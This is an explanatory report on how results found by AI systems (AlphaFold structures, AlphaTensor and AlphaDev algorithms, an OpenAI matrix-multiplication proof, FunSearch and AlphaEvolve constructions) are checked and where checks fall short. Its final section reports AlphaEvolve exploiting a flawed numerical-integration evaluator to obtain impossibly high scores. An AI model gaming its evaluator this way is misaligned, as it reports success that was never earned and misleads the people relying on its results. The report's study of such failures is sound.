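The usual solution is *molecular replacement*. The crystallographer takes a structure expected to resemble the protein, finds the position in the crystal where it best reproduces the spots, and uses its phases to make a first map. According to *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, this works best if about half of the starting structure is within 1 to 2 Å of the true structure. A badly wrong prediction will therefore usually fail. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that molecular replacement with AlphaFold's predictions worked for 208 of 215 recent structures. Crystallographers had solved all 215 by other means, probably because molecular replacement had failed with the models they had.

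A map made with borrowed phases tends to look like the model that supplied them, so a good match can be misleading. To guard against this, crystallographers set aside a small share of the spots, often 5 or 10 percent, and adjust the model using the rest. They try to lower the R factor, which they calculate by adding up the differences between the model's wave heights and the measured ones, then dividing by the measured total. Atoms placed at random give an R of about 59 percent. The same calculation on the spots set aside gives *R-free*. Adjustments that only fit noise lower R but not R-free.

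*Activity and Crystal Structure of the Adherent-Invasive Escherichia coli Tle3/Tli3 T6SS Effector/Immunity Complex* describes a project that had stalled until the researchers used AlphaFold. They predicted the structures of both proteins in the complex, removed the loops predicted with low confidence, and used the rest for molecular replacement. The finished model had an R of 23.4 percent and an R-free of 26.8 percent, so it matched the diffraction spots withheld from fitting almost as well as those used to fit it.

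Sometimes the prediction fits the raw data better than the published structure does. CASP's 2020 targets included three small proteins that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR, which measures molecules in solution. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that for two of them AlphaFold's structure fitted the data at least as well as the experimenters' own. AlphaFold did worse on the third protein, which was very flexible. Crystals also distort proteins by packing them together. One CASP assessor looked at 105 amino acids where the best predictions differed from the crystal structure, and 64 of them were close to a neighbouring molecule. A prediction can therefore score low partly because of the experiment, a problem that doesn't arise when checking a factorisation by multiplying the factors.

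### How often confident predictions are wrong

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, compared 102 predictions directly with electron density maps. They made the maps using AlphaFold predictions but not the published structures, so any remaining bias should have favored AlphaFold. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Correcting for slight warping of the whole molecule, which caused some of the gap, raised the predictions' average to only 0.67.

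AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called *pLDDT*. Terwilliger and colleagues sorted the errors by this score. For comparison, they measured how much a protein's structure differs between two crystals in which the molecules pack differently.

| Confidence score | Median error | More than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
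| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even the most confident predictions differed from experiment about twice as much as two experiments differed from each other. This matters little to someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but a great deal to a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket. The chemist also needs to know the direction of the side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Among amino acids with a confidence score of 70 or more, 20 percent of the predicted side chains were in a different position from the published structure, and the experimental data clearly ruled out 7 percent. Between pairs of crystal structures of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 percent. Predictions were wrong just as often for the amino acids that the original papers had singled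 out for discussion as for the others.

Nobody would have found these errors by inspecting the predictions. Crystallographers routinely check whether the angles in a structure are physically plausible, and AlphaFold's predictions did better on this check than the published structures. Only 0.2 percent of the predicted side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5 percent of the published ones.

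### Trusting structures that nobody has checked

By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger collection made with another program, ESMFold2. Laboratories will never measure more than a tiny fraction of these structures, so users mostly rely on confidence scores.

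AlphaFold's confidence score forecasts how well the distances between each amino acid and its neighbours will match an experiment. The score comes from the same network as the structure, so even a score of 95 doesn't mean that anyone has checked the prediction against an experiment. Lean's kernel, by contrast, examines every proof it accepts. People trust AlphaFold's forecasts because they have a good record. Jumper and colleagues tested them on 10,795 chains newer than the training data, and on average they were within about two points of the true figure. The correlation was 0.76, so individual forecasts could still be well off.

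Such a record can be used to estimate how many errors a group of predictions contains, but not where they are. By Terwilliger's figures, about 100 of every 1,000 amino acids scoring over 90 can be expected to be more than 2 Å out of place. This estimate is reliable only if the new proteins resemble those in the sample. In Terwilliger's sample, 86 percent of the amino acids scored over 90, compared with only 36 percent across all human proteins. Protein designers search for sequences that score well, so their proteins resemble the sample even less.

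A system can predict structures well and still be poor at judging which of its predictions are right. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on structure prediction. With access to databases, the agents did reasonably well, but they chose between their own attempts barely better than chance. AlphaFold 2 is much better at this. At CASP in 2024, groups had to pick the best structures from about 8,000 candidates per protein, and the scores supplied with the AlphaFold models did better than any independent method.

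The score works best as a warning about *disordered* regions, parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still draws something there, often a long loose ribbon, but usually gives it a low score. In human proteins 42 percent of amino acids score under 70, and many of these are probably disordered. Other problems are harder to spot:

- **Large-scale arrangement.** The score concerns each amino acid's neighbourhood, so two halves of a protein can both score well and still be at the wrong angle to each other.
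- **Alternative shapes.** Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and a single prediction shows only one.
- **Partners.** AlphaFold 2 takes no account of drugs, metal ions or other small molecules. Its standard version also models each chain alone. It predicted a compact shape for one protein in Terwilliger's sample that really swaps parts with a second copy of itself.
- **Mutations.** A mutation can stop a protein from folding, but it changes only one letter among all the related sequences that AlphaFold looks up. The program may return almost the same shape with almost the same confidence.
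- **Proteins with few known relatives.** These include many viral proteins, for which AlphaFold has less evolutionary evidence to use.

These methods can sometimes predict the effect of a mutation. In 2022, several CASP groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make a protein swap parts in a way nobody had seen before.

### Results since AlphaFold 2

By 2024, CASP had little left to measure in predictions of single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one entrant had predicted the overall fold of each target correctly. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for most proteins, predictions probably agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced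 in 2024, can also model DNA, RNA and small molecules, but for proteins it was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2.

Results were worse where there was less evidence to learn from. An antibody and its target have not evolved together, so there are no matching changes to show where they touch. Even the most successful group did poorly on three of eight such pairs. For RNA, which has far fewer known structures, neural networks did no better than older methods, and both did badly unless a related structure was available. On targets that the organisers considered relatively easy, AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules with a median error of just over 1 Å. The organisers regard that as a realistic limit for chemists deciding what to make next, so about half of its answers were good enough. Among ten targets with more than one shape, the assessors counted five partial successes, only one of which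 involved an accurate structure of a previously unknown shape.

Confidence scores for complexes are also less developed. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for the surface where two proteins meet into probabilities that the prediction reaches a set standard. A biologist can use "80 percent likely to be acceptable" more easily than a raw score, but that probability is still based on how accurate predictions were for other complexes.

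The latest round, CASP17, ended with a meeting in Rome in late 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers by estimated quality. The rankings don't show how close the team's predicted structures were to the experimental ones.

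CASP17 also chose its proteins differently, asking laboratories for hard cases and telling them that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is "likely not a CASP-grade challenge". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how reliable the programs are on ordinary proteins. That evidence has to come from structures that laboratories determine for other reasons. If laboratories stop determining the structures of proteins that already have confident predictions, there will be no new evidence about the predictions people are most inclined to trust unchecked.

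## Algorithms found by AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 DeepMind published new algorithms for multiplying matrices, found by AlphaTensor, a system based on the company's chess and Go programs. Anyone can check these algorithms completely with a few lines of code. The next year a related system, AlphaDev, produced sorting routines that were added to a standard C++ library. It is easy to confirm that all these algorithms give correct answers, harder to measure how fast they are, and much harder to prove that nothing faster exists.

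### Matrix multiplication as a table

Take two 2×2 matrices and their product:

```
[a1 a2]   [b1 b2]   [c1 c2]
[a3 a4] × [b3 b4] = [c3 c4]
```

The schoolbook method computes c1 as a1b1 + a2b3 and the other three entries in the same way, using eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven:

```
m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4)      c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
m2 = (a3 + a4) b1            c2 = m3 + m5
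m3 = a1 (b2 − b4)            c3 = m2 + m4
m4 = a4 (b3 − b1)            c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a1 + a2) b4
m6 = (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2)
m7 = (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4)
```

Replacing one multiplication with many additions saves time when the four entries of each matrix are large blocks of a bigger matrix, because multiplying large blocks takes much longer than adding them. It doesn't help when the entries are single numbers. Applying the scheme repeatedly, to blocks within blocks, multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.81 operations, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method.

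*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes matrix multiplication as a three-way table, which makes the scheme easier to check. The table has a row for each a, a column for each b and a layer for each c, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A cell holds 1 if the product of its a and b is one of the terms added to get its c, and 0 otherwise. The c1 layer has 1s for a1b1 and a2b3 and zeros in the other fourteen cells.

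Each of Strassen's seven multiplications has a table of its own, built from three lists of four weights. The first list gives the weights of the a's, the second those of the b's, and the third shows where the result goes. For m1 all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1), because m1 multiplies a1 + a4 by b1 + b4 and goes into c1 and c4. The number in each cell is the product of its three weights. Strassen's scheme is correct if the seven tables add up to the original one. In the c1 layer they add up like this:

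```
        b1       b2      b3       b4
a1      1        0       0        1 − 1
a2      0        0       1        1 − 1
a3      0        0       0        0
a4      1 − 1    0       1 − 1    1 − 1
```

In this layer, five cells cancel, and the two that should hold 1 do. Once the other three layers match too, the check is complete. For any input, both methods give sums of products of an a and a b, and the table records how often each product appears. If all 64 numbers match, the two methods agree on every input.

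### AlphaTensor's game

AlphaTensor searched for such schemes by playing a single-player game. The game starts with the table for the multiplication to be sped up. On each move, the player chooses three lists of weights, and the game subtracts the table they define from the current one. The player tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move loses a point, so the schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7. A player who runs out of moves also gets a penalty based on how many more moves might be needed to reach zero.

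At most sizes of interest, the player has more than a trillion possible moves. A neural network picks out some of them and estimates how many more moves the game will take, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Fawzi and colleagues made five million puzzles with known solutions by choosing the lists of a scheme at random and adding up their tables, which is much easier than finding a scheme for a given table. They trained the network on these puzzles as well as on its own games.

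A search this long is likely to find wrong answers that a flawed evaluator would accept. In this game the evaluator only subtracts whole numbers, so no rounding error can hide a mistake, and any sequence of moves that ends in zeros is a correct algorithm. However, its score counts only multiplications and ignores additions.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

For 4×4 matrices the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, of which 64 hold a 1. Applying Strassen's scheme to blocks and then within each block takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 for arithmetic modulo 2, in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. To check it, a program counts how many of the 47 terms put a 1 in each cell. The count must be odd in the 64 cells that should hold 1 and even in the other 4,032. The program examines 192,512 zeros and ones, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

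The 47-multiplication scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where two 1s in the same cell cancel instead of adding up to 2. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not beat 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, though it found over 14,000 essentially different ways to reach that number. It did improve the record for some other sizes, such as 4×5 times 5×5, where it cut the number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

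Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's schemes for multiplying small matrices of a special type by a vector, and they extended it to all sizes. They could check each small scheme with a table, but they had to prove that the general one was correct.

Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a way to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's algorithm, without using a neural network.

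In May 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the high-scoring ones, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The scheme has weights involving halves and i, the square root of −1, and is too complicated to follow by eye. A member of the Lean community checked it by using an algebra program to expand the formulas with symbols in place of numbers. After simplification, they matched the ordinary matrix product.

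Some mathematicians replied that 48 was an old number. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had used the identity

a1b1 + a2b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1a2 − b1b2.

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four products, so it needs two multiplications like the first one on the right-hand side of Winograd's identity, or 32 for all 16 entries. The products of two a's are the same along a row, and those of two b's are the same down a column, which adds 8 + 8 for a total of 48. A later version by Abraham Waksman needs only 46. But expanding the right-hand side gives b2a2 where the left has a2b2. These are equal for numbers but usually different for matrices, so Winograd's method fails on blocks and can't be repeated inside a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme also uses 48 multiplications, but it works on blocks because it keeps every a to the left of every b.

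Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic gave a more direct reply. They found a scheme that also uses 48 multiplications and works on blocks, but needs no complex numbers, only the ability to divide by 2.

### Proving that nothing is faster

A valid scheme with 47 terms doesn't rule out one with 46, and no similar check would. A brute-force search, even modulo 2, would have to try every set of 46 terms, and the number of sets has more than 600 digits. When AlphaTensor appeared, nobody knew the smallest possible number of terms even for 3×3 matrices.

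Theorists mostly ask about very large matrices. They define the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, ω, as the smallest power for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations, allowing an arbitrarily small margin in the power. It is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. Any scheme that works on blocks gives an upper bound, and Strassen's gives 2.81. By August 2026, decades of work, lately with AlphaEvolve's help, had lowered the bound to 2.371177. OpenAI then lowered it to below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in a preprint dated 2 October.

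OpenAI's October proof showed that algorithms arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but did not construct any. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit construction based on one of OpenAI's ideas. Suppose we want to multiply the same polynomial A by three others, P₁, P₂ and P₃. We multiply A by P₁ − zP₂ and by P₂ − zP₃, then add z times the second result to the first:

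AP₁ − zAP₂ + zAP₂ − z²AP₃ = AP₁ − z²AP₃.

The middle terms cancel. With a longer list of polynomials, the power of z at the end is high enough to keep the two remaining products from overlapping. We can then read off both and compute the ones in between, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. This saves nothing yet, because the polynomials we multiply have become slightly longer. But the result has a run of zeros between those two products, and Pass uses that space for part of one more product.

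For large c, this trick multiplies the number of products by 1 + 2/c and the length of the polynomials by about 1 + 3/c. Pass repeats it in many variables and turns the result into a scheme for matrices. The exponent is 3/2 times the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, which approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4 as c grows. With c = 10, Pass's formula gives about 2.367, lower than any bound known before September 2026.

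*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also turns the result into an explicit method. Anyone could in principle write out one of Pass's schemes and check it cell by cell like Strassen's, but the schemes are far too big. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would be useful only for matrices much larger than anyone will ever multiply. This upper bound therefore needs a general proof too, and Pass had the AI system Aristotle write one in about 3,600 lines of Lean.

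Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the bound to every field (a number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), including arithmetic modulo 2. They also proved that no combination of the ingredients in the proof could give an exponent below 9/4, but they did not rule out other methods.

OpenAI answered that on 24 November with a 111-page proof that no method can. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Earlier lower bounds allowed this, since the best of them showed only that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant times n², such as 2.5n². Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value 9/4, because he had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP.

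*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument that no algorithm can beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. If one did, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a certain type of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The networks would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists. The proof has to cover every algorithm for every size of matrix, including algorithms nobody has thought of.

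Checking this result means following the whole argument or having a proof assistant do it, whereas a scheme can be checked by adding up a table. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof with a short challenge file for comparator. The file defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one step, and requires the outputs to match the matrix product exactly as formulas. The theorem is that the exponent for these programs is 9/4 over every field. By 5 December an outside group had rebuilt the proof, which is about 258,000 lines without Mathlib. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Lean's checker and a separate one written in Rust both accepted the proof, with only the three standard axioms. The Lean version also proves the theorem about networks, for which the written paper relies on companion papers.

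The Lean theorem covers slightly less than the paper. It applies only to programs that don't use division, though Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. It also leaves out the paper's bound for particular sizes, that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices that bound is only 12, so knowing the exact exponent doesn't settle whether anyone can beat AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications.

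### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev worked on much smaller programs that computers run all the time. Google DeepMind (2023) announced in June 2023 that AlphaDev's algorithms surpassed ones that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. A program that sorts a long list usually breaks it into short pieces and calls special routines to sort three, four or five values. AlphaDev wrote these routines in assembly language, using basic processor instructions that copy values between storage slots or compare them.

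AlphaDev searched for sorting routines by playing another single-player game, in which each move adds an instruction. The game runs the program on test inputs and rewards the player for each value that ends up in the right place and for speed, judged by either the measured running time or the number of instructions. AlphaDev's routine for three values had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best version its developers had, and its routine for five values had 42, compared with 46. AlphaDev found no improvement for four values.

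The instruction it saved for three values comes from what the developers called the "swap move". A simplified routine for sorting x, y and z shows how it works:

```
1. If y > z, swap y and z.
2. Set s to the smaller of x and z, and z to the larger.
3. Copy s into x.
4. If s ≥ y, copy y into x and s into y.
```

AlphaDev's move amounts to deleting step 3. If s is at least y, step 4 overwrites x anyway. If s is less than y, then s can't have come from z, because step 1 made sure z was at least y. So s came from x, and step 3 only copies x onto itself.

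Deleting step 3 would be a mistake without step 1. Given 2, 3, 1, a routine with neither step outputs 2, 3, 2 and loses the 1. A programmer who looked only at steps 2 to 4 would be right to put step 3 back.

People don't need to follow this reasoning to confirm that the shortened routine works. The routine only compares values and moves them around, so what it does depends only on their order. Three values can be ordered in 6 ways if they all differ, or 13 if ties are allowed. If the routine sorts one example of each of the 13, it sorts any three whole numbers. The same check takes 75 cases for four values and 541 for five.

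Ties matter and are easy to forget. If step 4 tested for s > y instead of s ≥ y, the four-step routine would still work. With step 3 deleted, it would sort all six orders of different values and the other six patterns with ties, but it would turn 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. Rewarding a search only on lists without repeated values would not favor the correct version.

### Measuring speed

The order check shows whether a routine sorts, but there is no similar check for whether it is fast, because running time depends on the processor, the compiler, the data and whatever else the machine is doing. The number of instructions can be counted exactly, but it is only a rough guide to speed. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, the AlphaDev paper, reports that for sorting five values, the developers gave the C++ library a routine based on 43 instructions even though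 AlphaDev had found one with 42, because the longer one led to faster C++ code.

The speed of AlphaTensor's algorithms had also depended on the chip. In one experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for measured speed on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms beat Strassen's on large matrices despite using more additions, because the compiler could combine the operations efficiently. But those tuned for a graphics processor did less well on Google's own AI chip, and vice versa. The researchers took the median of 200 runs to reduce noise, which makes the measurement more reliable for the chip tested but doesn't show how fast the algorithm would be on another.

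LLVM's libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library, accepted AlphaDev's routines after review. They were the first change to that part of the library in over a decade, and *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* estimates that computers call them trillions of times a day. The developers had translated the routines from assembly into C++ before submitting them. A compiler may turn that C++ into different instructions, so the order check covers the running code only if someone repeats it on the compiled version.

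AlphaDev's routines sped up sorting by up to 70 percent for lists of five values, but only by about 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000, where the short routines do a small part of the sorting. Some of the improvement came from AlphaDev's swap move and some from avoiding branches, the points where a program chooses which instructions to run next. Processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong. Programmers had known for years how to avoid branches in small sorting routines, so not all of the 70 percent gain came from AlphaDev's discoveries. Avoiding branches also helps less when a list is already nearly in order, because the processor's predictions are usually right.

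Programmers soon pointed out that the discovery was small. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed the original three-value code to GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot model, which suggested deleting the same instruction. In July 2023 Cassio Neri published another routine in a note called *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. Checking the 13 cases can show whether Neri's routine sorts correctly, but whether it is faster depends on the machine that runs it.

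## Constructions found by program search: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind had to turn each problem into a game before AlphaTensor or AlphaDev could work on it. In December 2023 the company introduced FunSearch, which needs only an evaluator and a simple program that a language model repeatedly rewrites to improve. Mathematicians have used FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, to find record-breaking arrangements of points, networks and other objects. The programs that build these objects are often hard to follow, but this matters little if a computer can check the objects. The evaluator is the weak point, because many evaluators have had flaws that a search could exploit.

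### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch as a loop:

1. FunSearch picks two programs from its collection, favouring high scores, and shows them to the language model with the better one second.
2. The language model writes a third version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores what it produces. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, take too long or produce something invalid.
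4. The rest join the collection, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch divides its collection of programs into separate groups. Every four hours it empties the half of the groups whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a good program from a surviving group. Keeping the groups separate gives several approaches time to develop before one dominates.

For each result, a model with no special training on the problems generated about a million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model makes little use of what the problem is about and mainly supplies varied, working code with an occasional interesting idea. The check is therefore the only reason to trust a program's output.

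### A set of 512 points

Scientific American introduces FunSearch's best-known result through the card game Set. Each card has four features (number, shape, colour and shading), each with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A *cap set* is a collection of cards with no sets in it. The game has 81 cards, and the largest cap set has 20.

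Mathematicians write the three values as 0, 1 and 2, and ask the same question for any number of features, which they call dimensions. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes a forbidden triple. Where the two have the same digit, the third has it too, and where they differ, the third has the remaining digit. In eight dimensions, for example, the first two points below rule out the last:

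```
0 1 2 0 1 2 0 1
0 2 2 1 1 0 0 2
0 0 2 2 1 1 0 0
```

The largest cap set known in eight dimensions contained 496 of the 6,561 points until FunSearch found one with 512. To check it, a program works out the forbidden third point for each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs and looks for it in the set. If none of these points is there, the set is a cap set. A laptop can do this check in about a second, whereas a search has about 10⁷⁷⁹ candidate sets of 512 points to choose from, according to *X-evolve* (2025).

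FunSearch evolved a *priority function*, which gives every point a number, rather than a list of points. A fixed, human-written program then takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. Even a nonsensical priority function therefore produces a valid cap set, though probably a small one. For instance, taking the points in dictionary order gives the 256 points with no coordinate equal to 2. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found a function that produces a cap set of 512 points.

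*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) accepts that we now know such a set exists, but argues that we did not learn this directly from the computer's output, because a human mathematician verified that output. However, the verification consists of 130,816 lookups, which a computer can also do. A person only needs to confirm that the checking program uses the right definition.

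Reading the priority function showed that it checked whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from the two ends of a point, which helped the researchers write out an explicit construction of the set. Another evolved program, which built components for cap sets in much higher dimensions, treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. This revealed a symmetry nobody had specified. Restricting the search to symmetric components let FunSearch handle much larger ones.

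FunSearch improved the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension. Growth is measured by how large the nth root of c can get, where c is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The 512-point set gives about 2.18. The first of FunSearch's components raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric ones raised it to 2.2202. *X-evolve* reached 2.2203 in 2025. The best upper bound is still 2.756. These lower bounds also depend on a human-written proof that a finite component yields cap sets in ever higher dimensions.

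Nobody knows whether 513 points are possible in eight dimensions, since mathematicians have determined the maximum only up to dimension six. Later systems have also found sets of 512 points, but *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that newer language models may have seen FunSearch's program during training. A rediscovery is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, but this doesn't affect whether the points pass the check.

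### Packing rules with no proof

FunSearch also evolved rules for *online bin packing*, where items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed size before the next arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. If an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 100, best fit picks the bin with 75 and leaves a gap of 15. If no item is smaller than 20, the gap stays empty. FunSearch's rules typically choose the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise choose a bin that leaves room for another item.

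A computer can check exactly whether a packing is valid and how many bins it uses. But the claim that one rule is better than another is about future sequences of items, and the evidence for it comes from benchmarks. On a standard set of test problems, FunSearch's rule used 5.30 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81 percent for best fit. On the longest sequences from a different distribution, the figures were 0.03 and 3.79 percent. Neither result guarantees that FunSearch's rule will do better on other kinds of items.

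In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) lowered the average excess on the first benchmark to between 2.9 and 4.1 percent, depending on the language model. Their AI agents ran their own experiments between evaluations. One agent generated 400 sequences and found that 58 percent of the space that best fit wasted was in gaps smaller than 20, the size of the smallest item. It then wrote a rule based on this finding. Such a rule might lose much of its advantage if smaller items arrived.

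*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports a similar problem in pure mathematics, where programs that FunSearch evolves for a fixed set of cases tend not to work well on other cases. This does no harm in mathematics if people only want the object the program has already produced.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop on a larger scale. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines in any programming language. An evaluation can take hours in AlphaEvolve but must finish within about 20 minutes in FunSearch. AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger language models, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

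Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In one of them, *search mode*, it evolves programs that look for an object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on what it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. A series of programs, each useful only at one stage, may produce the final object, so nobody may be able to say why the search succeeded. The object itself can also be strange, such as a record-holding function with 50,000 steps that is so irregular it is hard to plot.

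In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. This is meant to lead AlphaEvolve to find a pattern in small solutions, but someone still has to prove that the pattern continues beyond the sizes tested.

The mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36. It fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thinks an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas AlphaEvolve took a day or two. Some successes needed help from the researchers, such as a problem about sets of whole numbers where AlphaEvolve beat the record only after they showed it code for a known construction.

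Because the study includes the failures, it shows AlphaEvolve's reliability better than a list of records would. It also shows that a construction can pass an exact check and still be far below the best known upper limit. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 balls in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central ball of the same size, one more than the previous record. The best known upper limit is 868, and AlphaEvolve had no way to lower it.

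Mathematicians have sometimes made sense of a strange AI-written program. Quanta reports that five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for help with a question about the ways to shuffle n cards, and it wrote about 50 lines of obscure code. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrinks to about five lines when n is a power of 2. The group used those lines to discover large, highly regular structures that were previously unknown.

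### From a pattern to a proof

Generalizer mode also produced new *Kakeya sets*. For a prime p, these sets consist of points with three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1. All arithmetic is modulo p, so a line that runs off one side comes back on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians look for sets with as few points as possible. When p is 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions, with 25 lines in each direction, so a computer can test any proposed set by checking at most 775 lines.

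One of AlphaEvolve's constructions works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Most of the set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which

y + z + x² + g  and  y − z + x² + g

are both squares modulo p, where g is (p − 1)/4. We can confirm that it contains the necessary lines. A line in direction (1, a, b) passes through the points (x, y₀ + ax, z₀ + bx), and along it the two expressions become

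x² + (a + b)x + (y₀ + z₀ + g)  and  x² + (a − b)x + (y₀ − z₀ + g).

We can always choose y₀ and z₀ so that these equal (x + (a + b)/2)² and (x + (a − b)/2)². Both are squares for every x, so the set contains the whole line. Two smaller pieces, in the plane where x is 0, provide lines in the remaining directions.

Counting the points is harder. A computer can count them for any particular prime, such as 53 points when p is 5, but only a proof can cover all the primes. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's programs to Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, and asked for formulas and proofs. The formula for this set is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, which slightly improves on the best earlier construction. They compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In three dimensions, they also used AlphaProof, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to turn one of Deep Think's arguments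 into a proof that Lean could check.

This didn't work in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a subject in number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise. It also gave only an approximate size, p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). Comparing this formula with actual sizes couldn't test it, because any finite list of sizes fits if the unknown constant is large enough. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions. AlphaEvolve could still find patterns there, but there was no quick way to check the general claim.

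### Impossibly high scores

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. On the first problem they tried, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could submit any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator estimated wrongly, which produced impossibly high scores.

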